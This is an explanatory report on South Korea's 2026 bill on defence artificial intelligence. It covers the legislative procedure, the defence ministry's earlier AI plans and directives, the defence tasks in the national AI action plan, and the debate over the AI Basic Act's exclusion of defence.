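# South Korea's first bill on military artificial intelligence

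## What the bill is and how a South Korean bill becomes law

The Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence (국방인공지능법안) is a bill in South Korea's single-chamber parliament, the National Assembly. It would create a separate legal basis for the armed forces' use of artificial intelligence. Thirty-three lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party and the largest opposition party, the People Power Party, filed it on 27 January 2026 and announced it on 2 February. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 but excludes defence. The bill's sponsors therefore see no separate legal basis for regulating how the military develops, operates and manages the safety of its AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (이, 2026) reported that the defence ministry wanted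 the bill, still not enacted in October 2026, to become law by the end of the year.

The two lead sponsors are Yu Yong-weon of the People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the Democratic Party. According to an agency report published as Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), they and their co-sponsors call it the country's first bill to manage defence AI comprehensively at the national level. That claim is right only for legislation, because the defence ministry had run military AI under its own plans and directives since at least 2022. The bill would bring this established activity under a statute. Boo described it as a foundational framework and played down the regulatory side. The bill's main parts are a deliberating committee, a policy centre, a research institute and a government plan every three years.

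### What counts as defence AI

The sponsors use "defence AI" broadly, to cover military AI from early research to maintenance after deployment. Much of it is routine, such as a language model that drafts meeting notes for a staff officer, or a logistics program that uses engine data to predict which trucks will need a new part next month. The term also covers surveillance software that scans camera feeds along a fence and flags shapes that look like a person rather than a deer.

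A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions for a person who decides, for instance by ranking possible targets for an artillery officer. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects.

Errors in AI-written meeting notes might waste an hour of someone's time, while a bad target ranking can kill the wrong people, even though an officer formally made the choice. One detailed rule would probably not suit both uses. But the categories overlap, because an image recogniser that flags a person at a fence can, with modest changes, feed a list of targets. The overlap is a decent argument for putting all military AI under one law, and the difference in stakes is a reason to expect that law to stay general.

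### Who sets needs, develops, buys and uses

The Ministry of National Defense makes policy, draws up the defence budget and answers to the Assembly. In September 2026 it called AI a core force of the future battlefield. It wanted "sovereign AI" (AI capability that the country controls itself) and the data, infrastructure and law to support it, according to 오 (2026), *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

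The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top military headquarters, decide which weapons and capabilities the forces need, based on requests from the services. The Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory, often develops them, and it has its own institute for defence AI. The institute's head, Kwak Ki-ho, told a forum in Seoul in July 2026 that victory in future wars would depend more on how fast a military connects its data and acts on it than on having the better weapon. 정 (2026) reported on the speech in *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*.

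The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) handles purchasing and checks the quality of what it buys, which the Army, Navy and Air Force then use. A targeting program can thus pass from the headquarters that requested it to a laboratory, then to a purchasing agency and finally to a unit in the field. If the unit finds a fault, it has to report it back through the same chain.

### From filing to the committee's vote

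Ten or more members can file a bill under the *National Assembly Act*. The steps below follow the Act as amended to January 2022. The sponsors give the Speaker the text, a statement of reasons and their signatures. If the bill needs public money, they also attach a cost estimate from the Assembly's budget office, or a request for one. This rule presumably applies to the military AI bill, which would found a policy centre and a research institute.

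If the ministry had drafted the bill itself, the bill would have had to go through several stages before reaching the Assembly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists them for government bills: consultation with other ministries, at least 20 days of public notice, a legal examination by the Ministry of Government Legislation, a meeting of vice-ministers, and then the State Council (the cabinet) and the president's signature. Members' bills skip all of these stages, which saves months, but another ministry may then raise objections for the first time in committee.

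The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee with jurisdiction over it, which for everything under the defence ministry is the National Defense Committee. The Speaker can also ask a second committee for its opinion, and the science and ICT committee, which handles the AI Basic Act, would be an obvious candidate for this bill. The committee chair normally posts the bill for public notice for at least ten days. Many bills pass through this stage. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendments to the AI Basic Act alone that members filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. On 7 August, two of them were at the notice stage and seven had gone to the science committee.

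A bill for a wholly new Act, like this one, gets slower treatment than an amendment:

1. The committee waits 20 days before taking it up, against 15 for an amendment, unless it votes that the matter is urgent. If the bill is still off the agenda 30 days later, it goes on automatically at the next meeting, although the chair and the parties' secretaries on the committee can agree otherwise.
2. A sponsor explains the purpose, the committee's politically neutral expert staff report on the bill, and members debate it as a whole.
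3. A subcommittee goes through it article by article. For a new Act, the full committee cannot waive this reading either.
4. The committee holds a public hearing, which it can vote to omit.
5. The full committee votes.

If members disagree, a third of the committee can demand a six-member coordination committee, with half its members from outside the largest party. The coordination committee has up to 90 days to agree on a compromise, which needs the support of four members.

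The National Defense Committee often changes a bill's text before passing it. On 14 April 2026 it passed 19 bills, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026). One was a committee version that merged two separate proposals on defence semiconductors. It provides for a basic plan, a promotion committee, surveys and research support, which are similar to the provisions of the defence AI bill. The committee evidently has no objection to framework laws of this type.

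A committee can also decide that a bill does not merit a plenary vote. The bill is then dropped unless at least 30 members request a vote within seven days. The defence AI bill has 33 signatories, so they could meet this threshold without other members if at least 30 of them joined the request.

That rule doesn't help if the committee never votes. For such cases the Assembly has a fast track, which needs the support of three-fifths of all members, or three-fifths of the committee, in a secret ballot. The fast track can still take 330 days: up to 180 in the committee, 90 in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and 60 before the plenary. It is therefore useful for moving a blocked bill, but not much use for speeding up one that both big parties already support.

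### The last committee, the plenary and the president

Nearly every bill that clears its own committee goes next to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee. According to Asia Economy's *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee is the 'Senate'*, this committee carries out a "systematic" review for conflicts with the Constitution or other laws, and a "technical" review for spelling, accuracy and clarity. For the defence AI bill, the systematic review would presumably cover its fit with the AI Basic Act and the existing law on defence procurement.

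The Legislation and Judiciary Committee has used its position to hold bills up, which explains the word "Senate" in the article's title. Oh reported in *'National Assembly Act Amendment Bill' Passed in Plenary Session on 31st* that in 2021 the Assembly restricted the committee to reviewing a bill's system and wording and cut its review period from 120 days to 60. If the 60 days pass without good cause, the original committee can start a procedure to take the bill to the plenary. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee has not always kept to system and wording. Asia Economy describes a bill on false information to which the committee added an outright ban on distribution. After a public row, the plenary removed the ban and passed the earlier version.

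A bill passes the plenary if a majority of all members attend and a majority of those present vote for it; a tie defeats it. Members from other committees may know little about what they are voting on. Asia Economy's *100 Plenary Agenda Items, Rushed Through Like Overdue Homework* describes a sitting with more than 100 items, where members could hardly have grasped the details of each bill without extra study. The committee chair's report is supposed to inform them, but the plenary can vote to skip questions and debate. For an uncontroversial bill, the subcommittee is therefore probably the last place where anyone argues over individual articles.

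The *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987) gives the president 15 days to promulgate the bill or return it with written objections. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law. The president cannot strike out single clauses. The Assembly can override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members present, provided more than half of all members attend. An Act takes effect 20 days after promulgation unless it sets another date, as laws that need new institutions usually do. The AI Basic Act passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect almost thirteen months later. Ministries use such intervals to write the decrees that fill in the detail.

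A pending bill lapses when the Assembly's four-year term ends, not when a session closes. The regular session opens on 1 September and lasts 100 days, so in 2026 it ends on 9 December, but the Assembly can take the bill up again in any later session of the same term. Going by the dates in *국회, 건축법 등 23개 법안 처리⋯상임위원장 6명도 선출* (조, 2026), the present Assembly, the 22nd, began the second half of its term at the end of May 2026, which puts the deadline in late May 2028. After that, somebody would have to file the bill again and restart the process. The Assembly will not be working for all of the remaining time. The same article describes how the People Power Party boycotted the Assembly's schedule until 21 July 2026 because of a quarrel over committee chairs.

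### Statute, decree and directive

The defence ministry can already write rules about AI, and it has written some. The case for the bill depends on what kind of rules they are.

A statute, or Act, is a law that the Assembly has passed. Article 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* allows the state to restrict citizens' rights only by Act, and Article 74 requires that the organisation of the armed forces be set by Act.

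A presidential decree ranks below a statute and above the ordinances that ministries can issue. The State Council deliberates on a decree and the president signs it, without a vote in the Assembly. A decree can cover only what an Act specifically delegates and what is necessary to enforce an Act, so it always needs a parent statute. The AI Basic Act is a poor basis for military rules because its Article 4(2) excludes defence.

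An internal directive (훈령) is an instruction from a minister to the ministry's own officials and troops. It needs no parent statute or cabinet meeting. It binds people inside the organisation, but outsiders generally cannot rely on it in court.

A rule that no unit may use a targeting program until an independent team has tested it could be a directive, a decree or part of an Act. As a directive, it could take effect tomorrow, but the next minister could waive it just as quickly, and it would bind a software contractor only through the terms of a contract. If it were a decree, the president and cabinet would have to act to change it, and the Supreme Court could review its legality if the question arose in a trial. As part of an Act, it would stand until the Assembly voted to change it. A minister who ignored it would then be breaking a statute, which is a ground for impeachment under Article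 65, while breaking the ministry's own directive is not a ground by itself.

The Assembly also has less oversight of lower-ranking rules. Ministries have ten days to send it any new decree, ordinance or directive that carries out an Act. Under Article 98-2 of the *National Assembly Act*, the standing committee must then check decrees and ordinances against the law, but it has no such duty for directives. The plenary can send a finding on a decree to the government, which must respond.

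The law of war already applies to a South Korean strike, whether or not software proposed the target, because treaties that the country has joined have the same force as its domestic laws. Passing an Act would settle little by itself. In the Lokmat Times report, Boo described the bill as setting out principles and accountability "at the minimum". The rest would be left to decrees under the Act, which the Assembly does not vote on before they take effect.

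## Military AI under plans and directives, 2022 to early 2026

The defence ministry began planning for AI well before anyone filed a bill. It issued one AI strategy in 2021 and another in March 2022, according to 이상열's 2024 master's thesis on ethics standards for military AI, *AI 윤리기준을 고려한 국방 AI 적용 가속화 방안 연구*. The second strategy divided military AI into AI for running the forces (guard duty, supplies, medicine, personnel), AI in weapons, and AI that helps commanders decide. Both strategies were policy documents that the ministry could rewrite at will, and the government that took office in May 2022 soon introduced a new programme.

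### Defense Innovation 4.0 and its AI centre

The new programme, Defense Innovation 4.0, was a military reform plan with 16 tasks. On 22 July 2022 the ministry made an AI-based force one of its six priorities and announced that it would found a Defense AI Center. The programme's basic plan followed in March 2023. Kim (2023), in *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰*, describes the three steps in which the ministry expected military AI to develop:

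1. Recognition: software picks objects out of sensor data, such as moving targets in video.
2. Judgement: software follows several targets at once and works out what is happening on the battlefield.
3. Decision: software compares possible responses and recommends one to a commander, for instance in air defence.

The third step is a decision-support system in the full sense, and the ministry treated it as the final goal.

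The Ministry of National Defense promised to "secure legal and institutional basis related to defense AI" under task 15, "Construct defense AI foundation", of its *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*. Under the same task, it promised to set up the centre and high-performance computing. It set a 2024 date for the centre but none for the legal basis, and did not specify whether that basis meant an Act or its own rules. Kim describes the centre as the means of laying that basis, so the two were probably closer to a single promise.

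The centre opened on time, in April 2024. The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence* (2024) described its role as overseeing AI development in the defence sector. The centre had about 110 civilian and military staff, according to Al Jundi's *South Korea Launches Research Centre for Defence Artificial Intelligence*. The staff were to work on teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, battlefield awareness and adapting civilian AI for the military. The defence and science ministers signed a memorandum on technological cooperation.

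The original plan was for the centre to do research and also link the AI planning, data management and development of the military services, the purchasing agency DAPA and the research institutes. These bodies each ran their own AI work, and Kim reports that progress was slow because nobody could coordinate it all. But the ministry placed the centre inside the Agency for Defense Development, where it became the AI research institute that Kwak Ki-ho now heads.

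The national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry published in February 2026, acknowledges the centre's limits. Policy, technology planning and evaluation remained with several other bodies. The institute could spend only from the budget for acquiring and developing weapons, which ruled out most quick trials of existing software. The centre became a research laboratory, although South Korea had modelled it on American and British centres that were meant to coordinate AI across a whole ministry.

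### Research already had a statute

Research on military AI already had a legal basis. A law on promoting defence science and technology required a long-term basic plan, and the current one, the defence science and technology innovation basic plan for 2023 to 2037, includes AI among ten strategic technologies. Planners derive individual research projects from it. No dedicated statute covered the use of AI systems after the research stage.

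Kim counted 837 core-technology projects that were under way or about to start. Of these, 108 were AI projects and 84 concerned crewed-uncrewed teams. Together they made up 23% of the projects and were to cost about 2.1 trillion won. Kim classed 38 of the AI projects as dealing with recognising and judging battlefield situations, 17 with command decisions, and only one with making battlefield AI explain its output. That project was to cost 12 billion won, about 1% of the AI money. Kim does not comment on this figure and worries more about the small share for network security. But a commander who must approve a recommended target needs a way to check the recommendation, and one project seems very little for that. The ministry could have funded more of this research without a new law.

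Some systems were already in service. In December 2022, DAPA finished fielding a system that merges images from several reconnaissance sources, recognises targets automatically and sends the results to command networks for strikes on strategic targets. In a lower-risk use, the ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, built a chatbot for finance staff in 2025 from an open-source language model running on the agency's own processors. The chatbot reached 90% accuracy in tests, and the agency was aiming for 95%.

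### Fewer soldiers and locked-up data

The ministry's main argument for AI is demographic. The action plan puts the standing forces, including both conscripts and professionals, at 450,000 in 2026 and a projected 350,000 by 2040, a fall of 22%. The plan also describes a shortage of junior officers, who find military service less attractive than they used to.

Software might make up for some of the loss of troops in guard duty. The Army's 5th Division has an AI centre for guarding the border, and the military intends to connect cameras, radar, thermal sensors and rail-mounted robots to such centres so that fewer soldiers can watch more fence. It is much less obvious that software can replace infantry or a company commander. A forecast of 100,000 fewer troops is therefore a good reason to automate some work, but the ministry needs other grounds for deciding which work to automate.

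North Korea's nuclear weapons, missiles, cyberattacks and drone incursions add a different pressure. 장 and 최 (2026) cite these threats in *AI 시대 미국 국방부 ‘최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)’의 등장과 역할 변화* and argue that a defence built on troop numbers is reaching its limits. Speed presumably matters more than labour here, because a missile or a small drone leaves very little time to analyse sensor data by hand.

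Data was the obstacle that developers complained about most concretely. The military treats most of what it produces as secret, so even the companies that build its weapons have limited access. The action plan's account of daily practice is rather bleak:

- Rules that cut military networks off from the internet keep developers away from the open-source tools on which most civilian AI depends.
- When a start-up and an arms maker work together, they typically send software and design files by e-mail, and the arms maker assembles the parts.
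- The military has no common system for classifying its data and only weak standards for its quality.

Slow purchasing makes the problem worse. The plan contrasts a weapons cycle of 10 to 20 years with an AI development cycle of 6 to 12 months, and notes that there is no separate procedure for buying software. Kim gives a lower figure of more than five years from the research decision to production, plus at least three months for the security check on a commercial product. By either estimate, a model would be several generations old on delivery.

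Kim cites an expert assessment that put South Korea 4.1 years behind the United States in defence AI but only 2.4 years behind in civilian AI. This fits the view that the military was slow to use technology the country already had, although such estimates rest on judgement and are not precise to a tenth of a year.

### The ministry's meetings of August and November 2025

By the summer of 2025 a new government was in office, and the ministry had begun using the term "AX", short for AI transformation. Vice Minister Lee Doohee chaired a defence AI conference on 29 August with officials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services and the research institutes. They heard reports on the AI projects for 2026, trials of crewed-uncrewed teams and companies' access to military data.

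Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced* also reports that the ministry had put its AI work under one office, the Office of Advanced Power Planning. It planned to open the post of office head to outside experts, with recruitment from September, and a task force had been reviewing the main AI questions since July. The ministry said that it now had "both organizational and budgetary foundations" for practical work and that the AI budget had risen significantly, but it gave no figure.

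The conference also presented two future assistants. An "AI policy assistant" would first speed up office work and later help the minister with policy decisions. An "AI battle assistant" would support commanders in combat. Its errors may be harder to catch than those in a policy summary, because a commander under fire may have nobody available to check its output.

Minister Ahn Gyu-back chaired the second meeting on 18 November, with about 30 participants, including the services' vice chiefs of staff and the chair of the defence subcommittee of the presidential AI council. They discussed the defence tasks in the draft action plan and the main projects for 2026. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) lists the short-term projects: hubs for joint work with companies, training, and "AX-Sprint", a scheme for bringing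 AI applications into use quickly. The two assistants, now called "AI policy staff" and "AI combat staff", remained long-term aims.

Ahn linked all this to the shrinking forces and called AI "no longer optional". The ministry's account again contains no budget figures. It reports discussions about giving companies better access to data, but no decision to release any. It also doesn't mention limits on what the combat staff may recommend, or who is responsible for a bad recommendation.

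### The defence chapter of the national action plan

The action plan of February 2026 turned these intentions into tasks with dates. It contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations for the whole government. Seven of the tasks are listed under defence, and the defence ministry leads on 23 of the recommendations.

| Task | Responsible bodies | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 74. Governance | Defence ministry, with DAPA, the Joint Chiefs and the services | Chief AI officer, defence AI committee and a bill by June 2026; data standards and a process for evaluating models by December 2026 |
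| 75. Acquisition | Defence ministry and DAPA | New purchasing system for AI by June 2026; software updates at least every six months for weapons and every three months for support systems by 2030 |
| 76. Data and cloud | Defence ministry | Rules for sorting data by June 2026; data catalogue by June 2027; secure cloud zone for companies by December 2027 |
| 77. Education | Defence ministry | AI master's degrees for serving officers and non-commissioned officers from the second quarter of 2027 |
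| 78. Security | Defence ministry, with the science ministry and the intelligence service | Roadmap by December 2026; protection of all defence systems by December 2030 |
| 79. AI transformation | Defence ministry, with the science and industry ministries | Hubs by June 2026; a general-purpose military AI model by December 2027; AI systems for combat by December 2030 |
| 80. Exports | Defence ministry and DAPA, with the industry ministry | Industrial strategy by June 2026; a place among the top four arms exporters by 2030 |

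Many of the first deadlines fell four months after publication, which was optimistic for a ministry that the same plan criticises for slow procedures.

Task 76 would go furthest towards opening up the data. In the secure cloud zone, arms makers and start-ups could use the military's training data and processors to design, train and test systems together, with virtual walls between security levels. The plan limits access to domestic organisations.

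Task 74 of the plan called for the defence ministry to introduce a Defence AI Act by the end of June 2026. The act's stated purposes are to provide a legal basis for the AI transformation and a framework for the organisations running it, taking account of the special nature of defence AI. They do not include safeguards. The 33 lawmakers had filed their own bill in January, before the plan came out.

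The plan provides for some testing. The general-purpose military model is to have a certification process and a way to return to an earlier version after an error. By the end of 2027, the ministry is to have a system for assessing the security and reliability of all its AI. None of the seven tasks deals with human control over weapons. The background to task 77 describes combat systems that operate with minimal human intervention as already becoming reality, but concludes only that officers need AI training.

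### Ethics standards and internal rules

In 2020, South Korea's science ministry issued a "human-centred" AI ethics standard for all sectors, as guidance without legal force. According to the action plan, the standard does not adequately cover newer risks such as those of generative AI. The plan gives the science ministry until June 2026 to replace it. Other ministries can ask for help writing guidelines for their own work, so the defence ministry could have had a military version without a new law.

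이상열's thesis proposes five criteria for trustworthy military AI: safety, transparency, robustness, controllability and accountability. It draws on interviews and a survey of 27 specialists from the services, the ministry and research institutes. The first of its eight recommendations is to establish ethics standards for defence AI. Any guidance the ministry had by December 2024 had evidently not settled the question of ethics standards for people working in the field. The United States had adopted five principles for military AI in 2020.

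A list of principles would have been of limited use by itself. "Controllability" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that somebody can switch the system off. Developers need to know which meaning applies, and testers need a pass mark.

Binding internal rules governed how systems were planned and bought. 이상열 discusses two directives, one on defence planning and management and the other on defence information systems, and lists the poor connection between them as one of the obstacles to military AI. Weapons and information systems follow different acquisition procedures, and a target recogniser could plausibly fall under either, depending on whether it runs in a missile or on a headquarters server.

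Security rules were more advanced. In July 2024 the ministry created K-RMF, a Korean version of the American military's risk management framework, which sets out the security controls a computer system must have. The ministry planned to apply it to military IT from January 2026. According to the action plan, work on a version for AI had not begun. The military also had too few sites to test AI models and too few independent bodies to certify them.

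### How much of this needed an Act

The absence of a statute explains only part of these gaps. The ministry introduced K-RMF without a defence AI law and could have added an AI version in the same way. The minister could also have used directives to require tests before deployment, to require records of what a system recommended and which officer accepted it, and to ban some uses outright. The ministry's own choices, and perhaps a shortage of specialists, better explain why such rules were missing or late.

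Much the same applies to a central office. 장 and 최 call for a single "control tower" for military AI, responsible for strategy, ethics and safety. Their model is the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which merged several older units in 2022. The Department set it up through internal memoranda. South Korea's action plan also expected a chief AI officer and a committee by June 2026. That was only the deadline for introducing the bill, so the plan's drafters cannot have thought that the Assembly had to pass it first.

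The case for a statute is stronger where the defence ministry depends on other agencies. The science ministry is to help with the military AI model, the industry ministry with robots and exports, and the intelligence service with security, but a defence minister's directive binds none of them. The plan mostly relies on "cooperation", and its recommendations lapse in practice if the next government loses interest. An Act could impose duties that survive a change of minister. Continuity is a real concern because Defense Innovation 4.0 gave way to the AX programme within about three years.

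Under existing law, the ministry can make some of its data easier for developers to use by sorting its files, lowering the secrecy level of harmless ones and building a secure room for companies. These steps would help developers a lot, because much of the material they want is ordinary imagery and equipment logs. But the ministry cannot use a directive to waive the statutes on military secrets or personal data, and it cannot force a private company to hand over training data unless the contract provides for it.

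The need for lasting budgets is the weakest argument for a new law. According to the action plan, the military lacks flexible multi-year funding for software that needs constant updates. But the Assembly votes on the budget every year, and the constitution already lets it approve spending over several years for a particular purpose. A defence AI Act could make a budget line easier to justify and give the AI institute a wider mission than weapons research, but it would not oblige a later Assembly to provide the money.

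## How the general AI law came to leave defence out, December 2024 to January 2026

The defence AI bill would fill a gap that dates from the drafting of the AI Basic Act. Assembly members first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, but no version passed before the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In the new Assembly, the science and ICT committee merged 19 bills into one text and passed it on 26 November 2024. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the text on 17 December, and the plenary vote took place on 26 December.

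The clause on defence came late. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, say it was added in the merged text, which the science committee passed after only two subcommittee meetings. They wrote for two civil-society groups, Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, and opposed the clause. They also report that the National Intelligence Service, the country's main spy agency, asked for it, but they cite no document, so this is best treated as a plausible allegation.

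### The Act's institutions

The AI Basic Act combines national strategy, support for industry and regulation in one statute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, analyses the law chapter by chapter. Four of its institutions matter here:

- The science minister draws up a national AI plan every three years (Article 6).
- A committee under the president approves the plan and decides on major AI policies. If it recommends a change in the rules, the ministry concerned must plan how to carry it out (Articles 7 and 8).
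- A policy centre studies the social effects of AI and the need for future laws (Article 11). Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, still listed it as missing in July 2026.
- A safety institute analyses risks and develops ways to test for them (Article 12). It opened in November 2024, before the Act passed.

In practice, the exclusion mainly affects the duties the Act imposes, because the military takes part in all this planning. In September 2025 the government renamed the committee the National AI Strategy Committee and enlarged it from 45 to 50 members. The law firm Shin & Kim lists the defence minister among the additions. One of the committee's eight subcommittees handles defence and security, according to ITIF, and the first three-year plan contains the seven defence tasks described above.

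### The duties and who bears them

The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or build products and services on someone else's AI. Government agencies can also count as such businesses, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. A person or organisation that only receives an AI product is a "user" and has no duties, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

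| Article | Applies to | What the business must do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | High-impact and generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI; label generated output |
| 32 | Very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Find and reduce risks over the life cycle; report the results to the science ministry |
| 33 | All AI products and services | Check before supplying them whether they are high-impact |
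| 34 | High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, keep records for five years |
| 35 | High-impact AI | Make an effort to assess the effects on basic rights |

A system is high-impact if it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed area. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometrics for criminal investigation or arrest, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add more by decree.

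The list of high-impact AI uses does not include weapons or targeting. If the Assembly had deleted the defence exclusion and changed nothing else, a program that ranks targets would probably still not have counted as high-impact AI, and few of the law's duties would have applied to it.

Enforcement is mild even for civilian companies. The science ministry can inspect a business and order it to correct a violation, but fines cannot exceed 30 million won, about $21,000. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

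### Article 4(2) and the decree

Article 4(2) excludes AI systems from the Act only if they serve defence or national security and fall within the scope set by presidential decree.

English accounts of the first condition differ. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* describes systems "developed and used exclusively for national defense or security purposes", and Future of Privacy Forum also includes "exclusively". Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* has "developed or used" for those purposes, without "exclusively". This third version would exempt far more systems. For example, a commercial translation program would qualify once an army office started using it.

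The science ministry had promised a draft decree by June 2025 but did not publish one until September. It opened a revised draft for public comment from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises draft Article 2, under which AI "used solely" for defence or national security is outside the Act and the decree specifies which tasks belong to those two fields. The boundary therefore depends on the task, not on which ministry owns the software. A final decree took effect with the Act.

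The ministry's summary does not identify who decides whether a system qualifies for the defence exclusion. A company can ask the science ministry whether its system is high-impact, and the ministry has 30 days to answer, which it can extend once by another 30, but the summary describes no such procedure for the defence exclusion. If the agency that uses a system decides, the defence ministry would in effect be approving its own exemptions, and outsiders would rarely know enough about a secret system to object. Lee reports that South Korea's human rights commission warned more generally that the decree's unclear wording would leave gaps and loopholes.

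### The debate of 17 December 2024

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the AI Basic Act two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol declared and then lifted martial law, and just after the Assembly impeached him. Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party member of the committee, had these events in mind when questioning the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, about Article 4(2).

According to Asia Business Daily, Kim Yong-min said that leaving the definition to a decree meant "broadly excluding everything". He said lawmakers' locations had been tracked during what he called the recent insurrection, and that AI under this exclusion might be used for the same purpose. He also said the Act should count defence AI as high-impact.

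Yoo answered that the AI Basic Act should go ahead as a basic law and that "new legislation should be enacted for defense-related matters" if necessary. Yoo similarly said of the proposal on high-impact AI that later bills should deal with fields that need their own rules. The committee also argued about copyright and the science ministry's powers of investigation, and approved the Act the same day.

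The first objection is overstated on the text alone, because a decree cannot exempt AI unrelated to defence or security, and Article 4(2) would exempt nothing without a decree. But "national security" can be read broadly, and the government, which benefits from a broad reading, also writes the decree. Kim Yong-min was right that the Assembly was voting on an exclusion without knowing how much it would cover.

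The example of the tracked lawmakers is less convincing as an argument about this Act. Face recognition for an arrest is on the high-impact list, so without the exclusion a supplier would have had to manage its risks and keep records. Those records might have helped investigators afterwards, but they would hardly have stopped an agency that was willing to track members of parliament, particularly since the Act puts no duties on users.

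The third proposal would have changed the most because it would also have closed the gap in the list. It would have required suppliers of military AI to provide for human supervision and document their safety measures. In reply, Yoo did not explain why such duties were unsuitable for defence and set no deadline for the separate law.

The promise got little attention afterwards. In the remarks quoted in Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passed in Plenary Session*, Yoo called the Act "not the end but the beginning" when it passed the plenary, and spoke of decrees, support for industry and computing infrastructure. The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. Going by the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of contents, the new articles concern research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. The defence AI bill came thirteen months after Yoo's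 answer and five days after the exclusion took effect.

### Reasons for leaving defence out

Yoo's argument was only about the form of legislation. There are better reasons for treating the military separately, and most follow from how the Act works.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for leaving defence out of the law. A supplier of high-impact AI must post the main points of its risk plan on its website or at its premises, along with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. It may leave out trade secrets. A missile-defence program could not reasonably publish this information, because an enemy could learn something even from a general account of the training data. But the Assembly could have required the same plan in a classified file, checked by inspectors with the necessary clearance.

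The argument about speed is weaker. A unit that meets a new type of drone may need a software update within days, while confirmation of high-impact status can take up to 60 days. But companies don't have to request confirmation, and 60 days is a small part of the military's purchasing cycle. An emergency exception would have covered urgent cases.

Military AI also carries different risks. The Act treats harm to people as something a supplier should prevent, but a weapon is meant to harm its intended targets. The Act's rules on explaining results make sense for a rejected loan applicant, but not for an enemy tank crew. This is a good reason for separate rules on targeting, but it doesn't justify excluding everything the forces do, because software that ranks sergeants for promotion raises the same problems as software that ranks job applicants in a bank.

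International humanitarian law, the law of war, already requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. These rules suit an artillery strike much better than a product-safety law does. But they apply to armed conflict, so they are of little use for peacetime surveillance or personnel decisions, and they do not specify how many test images a developer needs.

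### Reasons for keeping it in

The main objection is that nobody outside the security agencies has to check their AI. Under the AI Basic Act, the science ministry can demand documents from a supplier whose customers it does not control. For excluded systems, the defence ministry itself sets the requirements, buys the product and investigates its failures. Chang and colleagues find this especially worrying because of the intelligence service's record of human rights violations and the military's part in martial law. The national AI action plan does at least require the intelligence service to follow statutory procedures, including reports to the Assembly, for its AI security work and the budget for that work.

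The exclusion also means that the Act does not provide for assessing the harm a military system might do to people's rights. Article 35 requires civilian companies only to make an effort to carry out such assessments, so the loss is limited. The article's one practical incentive is that government agencies must give priority to assessed products. The defence ministry is a large buyer and could have used that incentive with its suppliers.

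Chang and colleagues proposed instead that the general law cover defence and security AI, with special laws passed where needed. The Act already allowed for this. In the December debate, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party pointed out, in connection with copyright, that special provisions in other laws take precedence over it. The draft decree treats medicine similarly. A company that fulfils its duties under the Digital Medical Products Act also fulfils the matching duties under the AI Basic Act.

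This proposal does not settle what a defence law should contain, but its strength is its timing. It would have kept the general duties in force until the Assembly wrote better ones, whereas under Article 4(2) no statutory AI duties apply to excluded systems in the meantime. The government would still have needed to protect secrets during that period, and it would have had to add military uses to the high-impact list for the arrangement to have much effect.

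The European Union made a similar choice. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. According to the recitals, the law of war is the more suitable framework, and national security is the member states' own responsibility. Under the same recitals, a company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the EU Act, although the armed forces remain free to use the system. The EU Act also covers a military system that is later used for a civilian purpose.

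### One model, three buyers

Suppose a South Korean company trains a general image-recognition model and adapts it for three customers. A hospital uses it to mark possible fractures on X-rays, a border agency uses it to compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs, and an army unit uses it to pick out vehicles in drone video.

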